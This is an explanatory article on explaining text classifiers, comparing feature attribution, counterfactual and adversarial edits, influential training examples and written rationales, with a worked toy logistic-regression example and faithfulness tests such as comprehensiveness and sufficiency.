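# Combining feature attribution, counterfactuals, influence functions and rationales to explain text classifiers

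## The four kinds of explanation and the proposal to pool them

A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of text, such as "positive" or "negative" to a review. Most classifiers output a label and a probability but no reason, and researchers have spent the past decade building methods that supply one afterwards. Feature attribution methods score the words of the input. Counterfactual methods edit the input until the label changes. Influence functions trace the prediction back to particular training examples, and rationales give a reason in plain language. In *Mediators*, Feldhus, Ravichandran and Möller (2022) proposed that an explaining system should pool all four kinds of explanation and draw on them as the user's questions require.

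Jurafsky and Martin (2025) write in *Speech and Language Processing* that the most common way to build a classifier is supervised learning, in which people label a set of texts and an algorithm finds features that predict the labels. In practice, this often means fine-tuning an encoder such as BERT, a neural network already trained on general text, by training it further on the labelled examples. The alternative is to prompt a large language model for the label, but Jurafsky and Martin warn that a prompted model may be unable to explain its choice. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) compared the two approaches on four benchmarks of film reviews, news articles and encyclopedia entries. Fine-tuned encoders matched or beat GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at much lower cost and delay, though neither of those models is still the newest in its line. The choice of approach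 affects which explanations are possible, because some methods need only the model's outputs, while others need its internal gradients or its training data. A customer who prompts a company's model over the internet usually has access to neither the gradients nor the training data.

### Terms for judging an explanation

All four kinds of explanation are post-hoc, meaning they are produced after training without changing the model. Feldhus and colleagues took their categories from a survey of post-hoc methods in natural language processing (NLP), *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021). The survey contrasts these methods with intrinsic ones, which rely on models designed to be interpretable. Post-hoc methods work on models already in use and cannot lower their accuracy. Critics reply that people shouldn't expect explanations from models that weren't designed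 to be explained. However, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point out that the claim that intrinsic methods are "inherently interpretable" also needs checking. Their example is attention weights, which researchers first took for a built-in explanation and later came to doubt.

A local explanation covers a single prediction, and a global one covers the whole model. Balkır, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2022) note in *Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods to Improve the Fairness of NLP Models* that most methods for text are local. The terminology is not fully settled, and Balkır and colleagues classify gradient-based word scores as "self-explaining" because they depend on the model's internals, whereas Madsen and colleagues classify them as post-hoc because they are computed on an already trained model.

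Two further terms matter more because people confuse them, which does harm. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what made the model predict as it did. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. An explanation that is convincing but wrong about the model may be the worst case, because the judge will take it for the model's actual reasoning.

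A third property, simulatability, is how well someone given the explanation can predict the model's output on other inputs. Hase and Bansal (2020) tested it in two ways in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. In forward simulation, people study examples with explanations and then predict the model's output on new ones. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and predict the output for an edited version of that input.

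Jacovi and Goldberg use a thought experiment to argue against treating success at a task like this as evidence of faithfulness. Suppose a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and get better at telling good predictions from bad, even though every highlight would be false. Hase and Bansal guarded against a related problem by balancing correct and incorrect predictions in their tests, so that nobody could do well by guessing the true label.

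Faithfulness cannot be measured directly. Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still describes it as an open problem. Nobody can observe the model's decision process directly, so researchers use proxies that rest on different assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because an explanation is an approximation that loses information, and a critic can always find some input on which it fails. It is more useful to know whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or group of inputs.

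### Five questions about one film review

Madsen and colleagues sort local explanations by the question each one answers. They illustrate them with "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy", a line from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which is a collection of labelled sentences from film reviews. Their imagined classifier labels the line positive with a probability of 0.91. Feldhus and colleagues reused the line and the questions, and wrote an answer to each question.

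| Kind of explanation | Question | Answer for the film-review line |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Which words mattered most? | "best" and "unpredictable" |
| Adversarial example | What would break the prediction? | Changing "best" to "finest" flips it to negative |
| Influential example | Which training examples influenced it? | "a delightfully unpredictable, hilarious comedy", also classified as positive |
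| Counterfactual example | What would be a valid opposite? | Changing "best" to "worst" and "unpredictable" to "predictable" gives a valid negative review |
| Rationale | What would a written explanation be? | "Unpredictable comedies are funny." |

These candidate answers show what each method could return. They did not come from running the methods on a real model, and the probabilities and scores in the survey are also made up.

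Feature attribution scores each input word by how much it contributed to the prediction. It stays close to the model but can only refer to words in the text, whereas a rationale can use any concept. Madsen and colleagues see a general trade-off in which more abstract explanations are easier to understand but may reflect the model less. The sample rationale illustrates this problem. It is a remark about comedies that would suit any classifier that labelled the line positive, and it omits "best", one of the two words the attribution highlights.

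An influential example explains a prediction by identifying a training text that affected it. An influence function estimates how the prediction would change if one training example were missing or had more weight. In the survey's illustration, the "delightfully unpredictable" review gets an influence score of 3.82, and a negative review, "loud and thoroughly obnoxious comedy", gets −1.51. A list of influential examples can expose mislabelled training texts and artifacts, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data but not in the task the model is meant to learn. An artifact can become visible when it is the only thing the influential examples share with the input.

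The remaining two answers both come from editing the input, so the five questions yield only four kinds of explanation. The two answers differ in whether the edit changes the text's true label. An adversarial example flips the prediction but not the true label. "The year's finest and most unpredictable comedy" is still praise, so a negative prediction is a mistake. A counterfactual example changes the true label as well. "The year's worst and most predictable comedy" is criticism, so the classifier is right to label it negative.

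Balkır and colleagues define a counterfactual more loosely, as a minimal edit that changes the model's output, with no condition on the true label, so the "finest" edit would qualify. The stricter definition is worth keeping because the two kinds of edit support different conclusions. An adversarial edit exposes a weakness in the model and is fairly easy to verify, since it only has to be a paraphrase that changes the prediction. A good counterfactual is harder to produce because it must change the true label, which does not depend on the model, while the search for it should follow the model's behaviour. Madsen and colleagues observe that these two aims can conflict.

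### The argument for a pool

Feldhus and colleagues consider written rationales the most accessible and plausible explanations, but warn that they can gain undeserved trust because the models that write them usually learn by imitating reasons that people wrote. Madsen and colleagues object more bluntly that those people had no insight into the classifier, so the rationale model learns how humans think about the task. Feldhus and colleagues say that other methods excel in faithfulness, but that people understand narratives better than numbers and probabilities, so a system should be able to present both kinds of explanation.

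Feldhus and colleagues also object to static explanations. A saliency map, the usual display of attribution scores as coloured words, conveys limited information and nothing about causes. Adding more to the display would not help, because readers can take in only so much at once. When people explain things to each other, they pick out a few relevant causes and wait for the next question. Feldhus and colleagues want a system to do the same with short "atomic" explanations, choosing both the kind of explanation and which candidate of that kind to give. The "mediator" in their title is a conversational agent that makes these choices, a design that later dialogue systems put into practice. Choosing well is a separate problem, and their position paper offers a blueprint for solving it but no experiments.

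Feldhus and colleagues cite Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, as having found that free-text models cannot give faithful explanations, but that paper's conclusion is much more hopeful. It examined T5, a language model fine-tuned to write the label and the rationale together, on commonsense questions and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. One test added noise to the model's input and checked whether the label and rationale got worse together. Another compared the input words that mattered to the label with those that mattered to the rationale. The model did well on both, and Wiegreffe and colleagues concluded that such models had "potential for producing faithful free-text rationales". They called these necessary conditions, so a model that meets them may still give rationales that don't reflect how it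 reached the label.

The evidence that attribution methods are faithful is weaker than the proposal assumes. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) describes post-hoc importance measures as promising at first, in countless papers, and then repeatedly debunked. An earlier survey by Madsen and colleagues found little consensus on which attribution methods are faithful, or even on how to measure faithfulness.

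So rationales and scores do not divide neatly into the readable and the truthful. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), whom Feldhus and colleagues also cite, give a better reason for pooling in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*. They ask what a person needs to understand behaviour, and their running example is a self-driving car that hits a wall. The car mistook a 20 km/h sign for a 50 km/h sign because there was debris on its camera, and a bump in the road then threw it off course. Someone who hears only about the misread sign will guess at the rest and may guess wrong. Jacovi and colleagues checked a wide range of explanation methods for the components a person needs, and every method left out at least one. They propose supplying the missing parts, or letting people try out contrasting cases until nothing contradicts their picture of the model.

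This justifies pooling explanations even if none is fully faithful, provided that they have different gaps. Sun, writing four years after the proposal, also treats the forms of explanation as complementary and none as sufficient everywhere. Whether several explanations help people understand a model better is a separate, empirical question. In an early study by Hase and Bansal, users rated a composite of four methods highly, but it did not clearly help them predict the model's outputs.

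Feldhus and colleagues give the explanations in the pool different roles. The user first forms a hypothesis about the model from attributions and rationales, then checks it against counterfactual and adversarial examples. Influential examples have no role in this scheme. On the film-review line, a user who sees "best" and "unpredictable" highlighted might suppose that the classifier recognises praise. The "finest" edit counts against that, since a synonym was enough to flip the label, and it suggests that the classifier depends on the particular word "best". The counterfactual is consistent with the idea that the prediction depends on the two highlighted words, but it changes both at once and so cannot show how much each contributes. Madsen and colleagues' invented figures for a similar edit separate the two effects. Changing "best" to "worst" lowers the probability of positive from 0.91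 to 0.59, which is still a positive label, and also changing "unpredictable" to "predictable" lowers it to 0.04.

### A toy classifier

With no real model behind the film-review answers, there is nothing to check them against. A classifier small enough to work out by hand removes that difficulty. The one below is invented. It takes the form of logistic regression, the basic method that Jurafsky and Martin teach, in which every feature of the text has a weight and the weights add up to a score:

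score = −1.5 + 2.0 (best) + 1.0 (unpredictable) + 0.3 (comedy)

A word adds its weight if it occurs in the text, and words outside the list add nothing. The −1.5 is the bias, the score of a text that contains none of the three words. "Best unpredictable comedy" contains all of them, so its score is −1.5 + 2.0 + 1.0 + 0.3 = 1.8. The sigmoid function turns the score into a probability:

P(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.8)) = 0.858

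The label is positive when the probability is above 0.5, which means the score is above zero. A text with none of the three words has a probability of 0.182, so it is labelled negative. The full film-review line also gets 0.858, because its other words have no weight.

Here the true contribution of every word to the score is visible, so anyone can check whether an explanation is faithful. A word's contribution to the probability depends on the other words in the text, because the sigmoid is nonlinear. Adding "comedy" always raises the score by 0.3, but it raises the probability by about 0.07 when the text is "best" and by about 0.04 when the text is "best unpredictable".

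The toy is also simpler than any neural classifier because, by construction, each word contributes independently to its score. Jacovi and Goldberg list, without endorsing it, the assumption behind word-by-word explanations that different parts of the input contribute independently. In a neural network, the effect of "best" can depend on the words around it, such as a "not" earlier in the sentence. The toy has no weight for "not", and it labels "not the best comedy" positive with a probability of 0.690.

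## Choosing which explanations to combine

A second explanation can be worth adding even when the first is perfectly accurate, because two classifiers can have identical attribution scores but different counterfactuals. The toy classifier's weights give each word's exact contribution to the score of "best unpredictable comedy", but a reader can't tell from those contributions alone whether removing "unpredictable" would change the label. With the toy's bias of −1.5, removing the word lowers the score from 1.8 to 0.8, so the label stays positive. With a bias of −2.5, the contributions would be the same, but removing the word would lower the score from 0.8 to −0.2 and flip the label.

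Counterfactuals are also incomplete, because they don't show how much the unchanged words contribute. Replacing "best" with "worst", which has no weight, lowers the toy classifier's score to −0.2 and flips the label. The same edit would give the same score in a classifier with a bias of −3.0 and a weight of 2.5 for "unpredictable". In that classifier, "unpredictable" contributes more than "best", but a search that stops at the first successful edit might never change it. Two explanations are complementary when each provides information that the other doesn't.

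### How readers fill the gaps

People often don't notice what an explanation leaves open. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) tested 200 people on explanations of models that predict disease risk from tables of measurements. The models were simple enough for the explanations to be exactly right, so the errors came from the readers. For each explanation, participants judged one statement that it settled and one that it didn't, for which the right answer was "cannot infer". With counterfactuals, 53% were right about the settled statement and 39% about the other. Scores for the overall importance of each feature were easier to understand, with 68% right about the settled statement, but participants were also more likely to draw conclusions that the scores didn't support. Participants who drew such conclusions were more confident than those who recognized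 the limits.

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people about a credit-scoring model to study the reasoning behind such errors. Seven assumed that the features changed in a counterfactual were the most important. Four thought that a feature's attribution score showed what would happen if its value changed. Delaunay (2024), in *Explainability for Machine Learning Models*, found another error in a study of models that predict obesity and reoffending. People who saw counterfactuals correctly named the changed features as important but added others, apparently from their own preconceptions.

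### Four criteria and a loose measure

Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, propose choosing the second explanation to correct what people are likely to misread in the first. They list what common types of explanation convey and omit, and three of the types are in this pool:

- Feature attribution conveys how much each feature contributed to one prediction. It omits how features interact and how much they matter across all predictions.
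- A counterfactual conveys which changes would alter one prediction, but not how the same changes would affect others.
- An influence function conveys the effect of one data point on a prediction. It omits how the data and features interact to produce that effect.

The list has no entry for rationales, whose most serious omission is that they don't show whether the stated reason played any part in the prediction. The counterfactual entry is also incomplete because it leaves out feature importance, which, according to the paper itself, people wrongly infer from counterfactuals.

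Xuan and colleagues then give four criteria for the second explanation. Novelty means it adds information, as when population statistics show whether one person's values are unusual. Granularity means it can give a broader or more detailed view. For example, location might matter most to house prices in general, while size matters most for one house. Non-redundancy means it repeats little of the first explanation. Pairing decision rules with counterfactuals fails this criterion because both describe the feature values that determine the output. Coherency means the two explanations have enough in common for a reader to connect them. A counterfactual for one person and a ranking of features across everyone have too little in common to meet this criterion.

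Novelty and non-redundancy are nearly the same requirement, and granularity can conflict with coherency. For example, a global ranking is treated as a useful broader view in the house-price example but as a mismatch when shown beside a counterfactual. So the criteria work better as a checklist than as a pass-or-fail test for a pair of explanations.

The paper also offers a measure of the new information that explanation Y provides to someone who already has explanation X:

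IG(Y, X) = H(Y) − I(X; Y)

H(Y) is the amount of intelligible information in Y, and I(X; Y) is the amount that X and Y share. The gain is greatest when they share nothing, but Xuan and colleagues advise against this because readers may struggle to fit two unrelated explanations together. If the overlap is large, readers put effort into the second explanation and learn little from it. Ideally, the overlap is small and the new information covers whatever people misread in the first explanation.

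The symbols come from information theory, where H is the entropy of a random variable and H(Y) − I(X; Y) is the uncertainty left in Y once X is known. But the paper defines no random variables or probabilities. It suggests estimating H from things like an explanation's length or number of features, and it writes I(X; Y) as the intersection of H(X) and H(Y), although entropies are numbers, not sets. Counting features gives a poor result even in the toy example. The attribution covers three words and the counterfactual changes one of them, so H(Y) and I(X; Y) are both 1 and the gain is zero, even though the counterfactual provides information that the attribution scores could not.

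Researchers have defined new information more carefully for rationales. *REV* (2022) measures how much more a rationale helps a chosen family of models predict the label than a vacuous rationale that merely restates the input and the label. *RORA* (2024) criticizes this comparison because the vacuous rationale already gives the label away and leaves almost nothing for the real one to add. Both papers measure information about the label, but someone choosing explanations needs information about the classifier.

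The 2025 paper left user studies to future work. A 2026 study by two members of the same team and a third researcher supplies part of the missing evidence. In its interviews, showing three kinds of explanation side by side did not reliably correct people's errors. Interviewees relied on a favourite and treated the others as confirmation. In an online experiment with 316 people, those who saw only an attribution recognised 28.7% of the questions it could not answer. The figure was 49.7% when a chatbot explained the attribution's limits and 65.7% when the chatbot also supplied a second explanation. This supports adding a complementary explanation once the reader knows why the first falls short. The experiment did not compare well-matched pairs of explanations with badly matched ones, so the four criteria remain untested.

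### From heart risk to text

Xuan and colleagues' main example pairs attribution with counterfactuals for a model that predicts heart attacks. The attribution shows that cholesterol contributed most, so a patient might conclude that lowering cholesterol is enough. The counterfactual shows that lowering blood pressure and exercising more would together change the prediction. On its own, it might convince the patient that these two factors matter most. Presenting both explanations corrects these likely misreadings, and both explain the same prediction for the same patient, using the same features.

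The cholesterol example only partly applies to text. Cholesterol can go up or down, but Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) note in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* that nobody can "increase" a word. Someone has to choose a replacement, and the result depends on the choice. In the film-review line, replacing "best" with "finest" tests something different from replacing it with "worst". The new word also has no attribution score, because it was not in the original text, so the attribution and the counterfactual have less in common than they would for tabular data.

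Counterfactuals also serve a different purpose in text classification than in medicine. A patient wants to know what to do, but few people want advice on turning a good review into a bad one. With text, counterfactuals are more useful for finding out what a highlighted word's "importance" means. Balkır and colleagues distinguish necessary words from sufficient ones. A word is necessary if changing it would change the prediction, and sufficient if keeping it would preserve the prediction whatever else changed. A good hate-speech classifier should treat "women" as necessary in "I hate women", since "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, but not as sufficient, since merely mentioning women is not hateful.

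A single attribution score cannot show both whether a feature is necessary for a prediction and whether it is sufficient, and a high score guarantees neither. Mothilal (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, tested this on tabular data with LIME and SHAP, two attribution methods that vary the input and observe the output. The top-ranked features were often neither necessary nor sufficient.

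Using the pair therefore also makes sense for text, though for a different reason. The pair works best if the edits change highlighted words one at a time, because the explanations then still overlap somewhat and readers can see which word changed the prediction.

Counterfactuals may also help a language model choose which words to highlight. In *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, both now several generations old, to name the most important words in a review. In some runs, the model first wrote a counterfactual. The researchers then masked the chosen words and told the model to fill the gaps to reverse the sentiment. With one word masked in sentences from film reviews, GPT-4o's label flipped in 69% of cases with the best counterfactual method and 62% without a counterfactual. On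 short product reviews, both figures were 69%. Each test used 100 reviews, so the gain on film reviews was seven sentences, and the experiment did not measure whether readers understood the model better.

### The other pairs in the pool

Attribution also works well with influential examples, which don't show which part of the training text mattered. Highlighting words in both the training text and the text being classified gives the reader a way to connect them.

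A rationale can easily repeat what attribution already shows. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) turned attribution scores into sentences and measured how much they helped another language model predict a question-answering model's later answers. Naming the top-scoring word made almost no difference. Quoting the top-scoring sentence in a fixed template raised prediction accuracy by 10 to 17 percentage points, but having a language model rewrite the evidence fluently raised it by only about two. So rewriting word scores as prose doesn't produce a useful second explanation. Reasoning that the question-answering model wrote before answering helped most, adding 18 to 24 points, while reasons it wrote afterwards added three to four.

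A rationale is worth adding when it contains a claim that attribution scores cannot express, such as "The reviewer was pleasantly surprised." An edit that removes the surprise but keeps the praise can test this claim, so counterfactuals complement rationales better than attribution does. Rationales and influential examples have little in common unless the rationale describes a pattern visible in the training texts. Counterfactual and adversarial examples are worth combining even though both are edits, because together they show whether the classifier responds to meaning or only to wording.

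### Questions, access, cost and misreadings

The choice also depends on what the user can access and how much computation they can run. The table draws on Madsen and colleagues' classification of methods by access, and it lists the computation needed to explain one prediction.

| The user's question | Kind of explanation | Access needed | Relative cost | Likeliest misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
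| What is this label based on? | Feature attribution | Gradients, or outputs only for methods such as SHAP | Low with gradients, high with outputs only | Changing the top word would flip the label |
| What would have to be different? | Counterfactual example | Outputs, and usually a second model to write edits | Moderate | The changed words are the most important ones |
| Could a harmless rewording change it? | Adversarial example | Outputs and a paraphrasing model, or gradients | Moderate | One failure means the classifier is unreliable everywhere |
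| Where did the classifier learn this? | Influential example | Training data, and gradients for influence functions | Highest for influence functions, lower for similarity searches | The shared topic is what made the example influential |
| Is there a reason in plain words? | Rationale | Outputs only if the classifier can write, otherwise a second model | Lowest, about one call | This is how the classifier decided |

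The interviews on credit scoring provide evidence for the misreadings listed for attribution and counterfactuals, although the attribution error is adapted here to text. The other misreadings are inferred from what each kind of explanation does not show.

Word highlights can also mislead because readers misjudge the importance that the colours show. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 people sentences in which colour marked each word's importance to the model, then asked how important a given word was. People rated short words as less important than the colour indicated. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced the word-length effect with Wikipedia texts.

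Influential examples are unavailable when the classifier is a large language model that customers can reach only through an API. Customers can search their own labelled texts for similar ones, but the model may not have been trained on any of them. The methods in the other four rows can still be used, but they take different numbers of calls to the model. Tan and colleagues put LIME and SHAP at 100 to 1,000 calls per prediction, or 100,000 to a million for 1,000 predictions. A counterfactual takes as few as three calls: one to label the text, one to write the edit and one to label the result.

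Asking the model which words mattered takes about one call. The answer looks like an attribution, but it is the model's own account of its decision and is open to the same doubts as a rationale. Even so, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that such accounts helped people predict a model's answers, and also made people more confident. When only an interface and a small budget are available, a sensible combination is a rationale plus a few edits to the input text that test its claims.

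### A moderator and a developer

A content moderator has only seconds to check a flagged post. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) timed 25 professional moderators at Snapchat as each judged 2,400 posts. Highlighting phrases and labelling them, for example as "target" or "dehumanising comparison", saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%, with no significant change in accuracy. A general description of the broken rule saved no time, and most moderators ignored it or looked at it only when in doubt.

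Those highlights came from human annotators and explained why a post broke the policy, not why a classifier flagged it. Attribution scores may not pick out the same phrases. The result still suggests showing moderators highlighted phrases first and offering an edit when the highlights look wrong. Suppose a classifier flags "I live with two women" and the highlight falls on "women". The sentence is still harmless after changing that word to "students", so if the flag disappears, the classifier was reacting to the mention of women. This edit counts as an adversarial example, although it corrects a mistake instead of causing one. Influential examples would take moderators too long to read, and they would probably skip a rationale that only restates the rule.

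A developer looking for a data fault has more time and usually has the training data. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, studied film reviews that contained ratings such as "6/10". Inverting the rating, so that a 1 became a 9, flipped 34% of a BERT classifier's predictions, which showed that the classifier relied on the number as well as the prose. Feature attribution alone put a number among the top five words for 64% or 78% of the test reviews, depending on the method. Influential examples alone, with every word counted equally, never did. The best combination of the two did so for 99% of reviews and the worst for only 48%, so combining methods did not guarantee an improvement.

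The combination matters more when the fault involves more than a single word. Some classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another learn to answer yes whenever the sentences share most of their words. Attribution on the input can't easily reveal this, because every word in the second sentence also appears in the first. Pezeshkpour and colleagues found the pattern by highlighting words inside influential training examples, a technique they call training-feature attribution. Exact influence functions required too much computation, so they used substitutes that required less.

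The developer therefore starts with influential training examples, with their important words highlighted, and then edits inputs to confirm the suspected fault. This requires test examples in which the fault occurs, and Pezeshkpour and colleagues call building such a collection the biggest challenge. The developer can leave out rationales, because a plausible reason for one prediction does not identify the training data responsible. If the classifier is a language model available only through an interface, the developer can still make the same edit to many inputs to find out how widespread a fault is, but cannot trace it to the training examples that caused it.

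## Scoring the words of the input

Attribution methods compare a classifier's output on a text with its output on altered versions of that text. They differ in which alterations they try and what they substitute for a removed word, and the words they highlight are hard to interpret without knowing both.

### Deletion

The simplest method removes one word and measures how far the probability of the predicted label falls:

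deletion score of word i = f(x) − f(x without word i)

Here x is the text and f(x) is the probability of the label the classifier gave the full text. In the toy classifier, removing "best" from "best unpredictable comedy" lowers the probability from 0.858 to 0.450, removing "unpredictable" lowers it to 0.690, and removing "comedy" lowers it to 0.818. The scores are therefore about 0.41, 0.17 and 0.04, which ranks the words correctly.

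Deletion takes only n + 1 calls to the classifier for a text of n words, but it fails when words are redundant. Suppose a classifier labels a review positive if it contains either "superb" or "brilliant". In a review with both words, removing either one doesn't change the prediction, so both score zero even though the prediction depends only on them.

### Integrated gradients

A neural classifier turns each word into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a gradient measures how much the output would change if one of those numbers changed slightly. Gradients are quick to compute but can be zero for an input that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though increasing x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0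 to 1.

Their method, integrated gradients, averages the gradients along a straight line from a baseline b, which represents the absence of information, to the real input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and zero on the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct answer, 1. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(b). A computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking that the total is close to f(x) − f(b). A word's score is the sum of the scores for the numbers in its embedding.

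For text, "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" uses a baseline of all-zero embeddings. No real text looks like this, but the paper argues that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero is a natural limit. With this baseline, the paper found that a question classifier treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

### LIME and Shapley values

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, makes many copies of the text with random words removed and runs the classifier on each one. It then fits a linear model g to the results, in which zᵢ is 1 if a copy keeps word i and 0 if not:

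g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ

The weights, which serve as the words' scores, are those that minimise the squared error

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly a copy's influence fades with distance. LIME also limits the number of words it reports. If the classifier is far from linear even close to the original text, no set of weights will be faithful, though a large error in the fit can be a sign of this. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of which were about atheism.

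Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) applied them to features under the name SHAP. A word's value is its average effect over all the orders in which the words could be added to the text:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

S is a set of words that doesn't include word i, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those words come before word i. In the "superb" and "brilliant" example, whichever word comes first accounts for the whole change in the model's output. Each word comes first in half the orders, so each gets half the credit.

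Calculating Shapley values exactly requires every subset of the words, or 1,024 subsets for ten words and more than a million for twenty. Kernel SHAP estimates the values from a sample of subsets. It fits a linear model, as LIME does, but with weights that Lundberg and Lee derived to recover the Shapley values. They showed that LIME's usual settings do not recover those values.

The toy classifier is small enough to compare all four methods on the same probabilities. "Missing" means that the word is absent. The LIME column is simplified to use all eight subsets of the three words, weighted equally.

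| Word | Deletion | Integrated gradients | LIME (simplified) | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| best | 0.408 | 0.410 | 0.437 | 0.432 |
| unpredictable | 0.168 | 0.205 | 0.194 | 0.190 |
| comedy | 0.041 | 0.061 | 0.057 | 0.053 |
| Total, before rounding | 0.617 | 0.676 | 0.688 | 0.676 |

Removing all three words lowers the probability from 0.858 to 0.182, a fall of 0.676. The integrated gradients scores add up to exactly this amount, as do the Shapley values. The deletion scores add up to less, and the LIME model predicts 0.873 for the full text instead of 0.858. With three words, Kernel SHAP is the same fit as the simplified LIME, except that it must match the classifier exactly on the full text and the empty one.

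All four methods return the same weights (2.0, 1.0 and 0.3) if they explain the toy classifier's score instead of its probability. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) discusses this choice for LIME. A linear model fits the score more naturally, but the resulting numbers no longer measure changes in probability.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also disagree when both are computed correctly. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with an input of (1, 3) and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit because x₁ is the smaller number along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values split the credit equally because the output stays at zero until both x₁ and x₂ are present. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

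SHAP also defines "missing" differently from the table. It averages the output over the values that the missing features might have had, so the scores explain the gap between this prediction and the average prediction (*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, 2019). If half of all reviews contained "comedy", the word would add 0.15 to the toy's score instead of 0.3, and a review without it would lose 0.15. Many implementations also assume that features are independent, which is a poor assumption for text because missing words can be replaced with ones that make no sense beside the remaining words.

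### Testing a highlight

A highlight made of the top-scoring words can be tested by removing it and then by keeping nothing else. Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when the highlighted words go, so a large value is good. The sufficiency drop is the fall when only those words remain, so a small value is good. For the highlight "best" in the toy example:

comprehensiveness = 0.858 − 0.450 = 0.408

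sufficiency drop = 0.858 − 0.622 = 0.236

Adding "unpredictable" to the highlight raises comprehensiveness to 0.627 and cuts the sufficiency drop to 0.041. Longer highlights tend to score better on both measures, so a fair comparison requires highlights of equal length. These measures differ from causal necessity and causal sufficiency, which measure how often changing the words flips the label.

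Raw values are hard to compare between classifiers. Raising the toy's bias from −1.5 to 1.5 leaves every word's weight unchanged but lowers the comprehensiveness of "best" from 0.408 to 0.049, because the probability is now close to 1 and barely changes when the word is removed. Sun describes normalising scores to allow such comparisons. A simple version divides each score by the fall in probability when every word is removed, which gives 0.60 for the original toy and 0.28 for the altered one, a smaller gap than between the raw values.

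### Why missing words mislead

A classifier trained on complete sentences may behave oddly on fragments. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) explain the problem in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. If a BERT model is trained to classify single words by sentiment, replacing the word with a mask token, BERT's placeholder for a hidden word, always produces the same input, which the model never saw while learning the task. Its output for that input depends largely on its starting weights and training settings, yet every attribution score is calculated from that output. The measured change in probability is real, but people expect it to reflect what the model learned from the data.

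Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words from an input. They applied each to random parts of the input and measured how much accuracy fell, using film-review sentences and SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Accuracy fell least with mask tokens and with a setting that stops the model from attending to the removed words. Zero embeddings, the baseline that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, did up to 10.45 percentage points worse than mask tokens with BERT on the film reviews. Filling the gaps with plausible words from a language model, which sounds more natural, was often more than ten points worse than the best method.

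To remedy this, they added copies of the training texts with random words missing, so that the model learns to handle fragments. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by 0.7 points on average, while accuracy on fragments rose by up to 22.9. On SNLI, the best highlights from a random search had an average sufficiency drop of −1.5 points with the ordinary model, meaning that it was slightly more confident when given only the highlights than when given the full text. With the retrained model, the drop was 15.4 points. The highlights had probably seemed near-perfect largely because the ordinary model behaved erratically on fragments. However, retraining produces a different classifier, so it can't help someone who needs to explain one already in use.

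A gentler test alters words without removing them. The software package *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) includes "soft" versions of both measures, which randomly drop parts of each word's embedding according to the word's importance score. This keeps the input closer to normal text, but it doesn't settle which attribution method is best. On film reviews, plain gradients did best of eight methods on both soft measures. On another faithfulness measure, which tracks how fast performance falls as the top-ranked words are removed, plain gradients did worst and a method called DeepLIFT did best. SHAP agreed most with human highlights. Dhaini and colleagues name DeepLIFT as the most faithful overall, particularly on the soft measures, but their figures contradict this.

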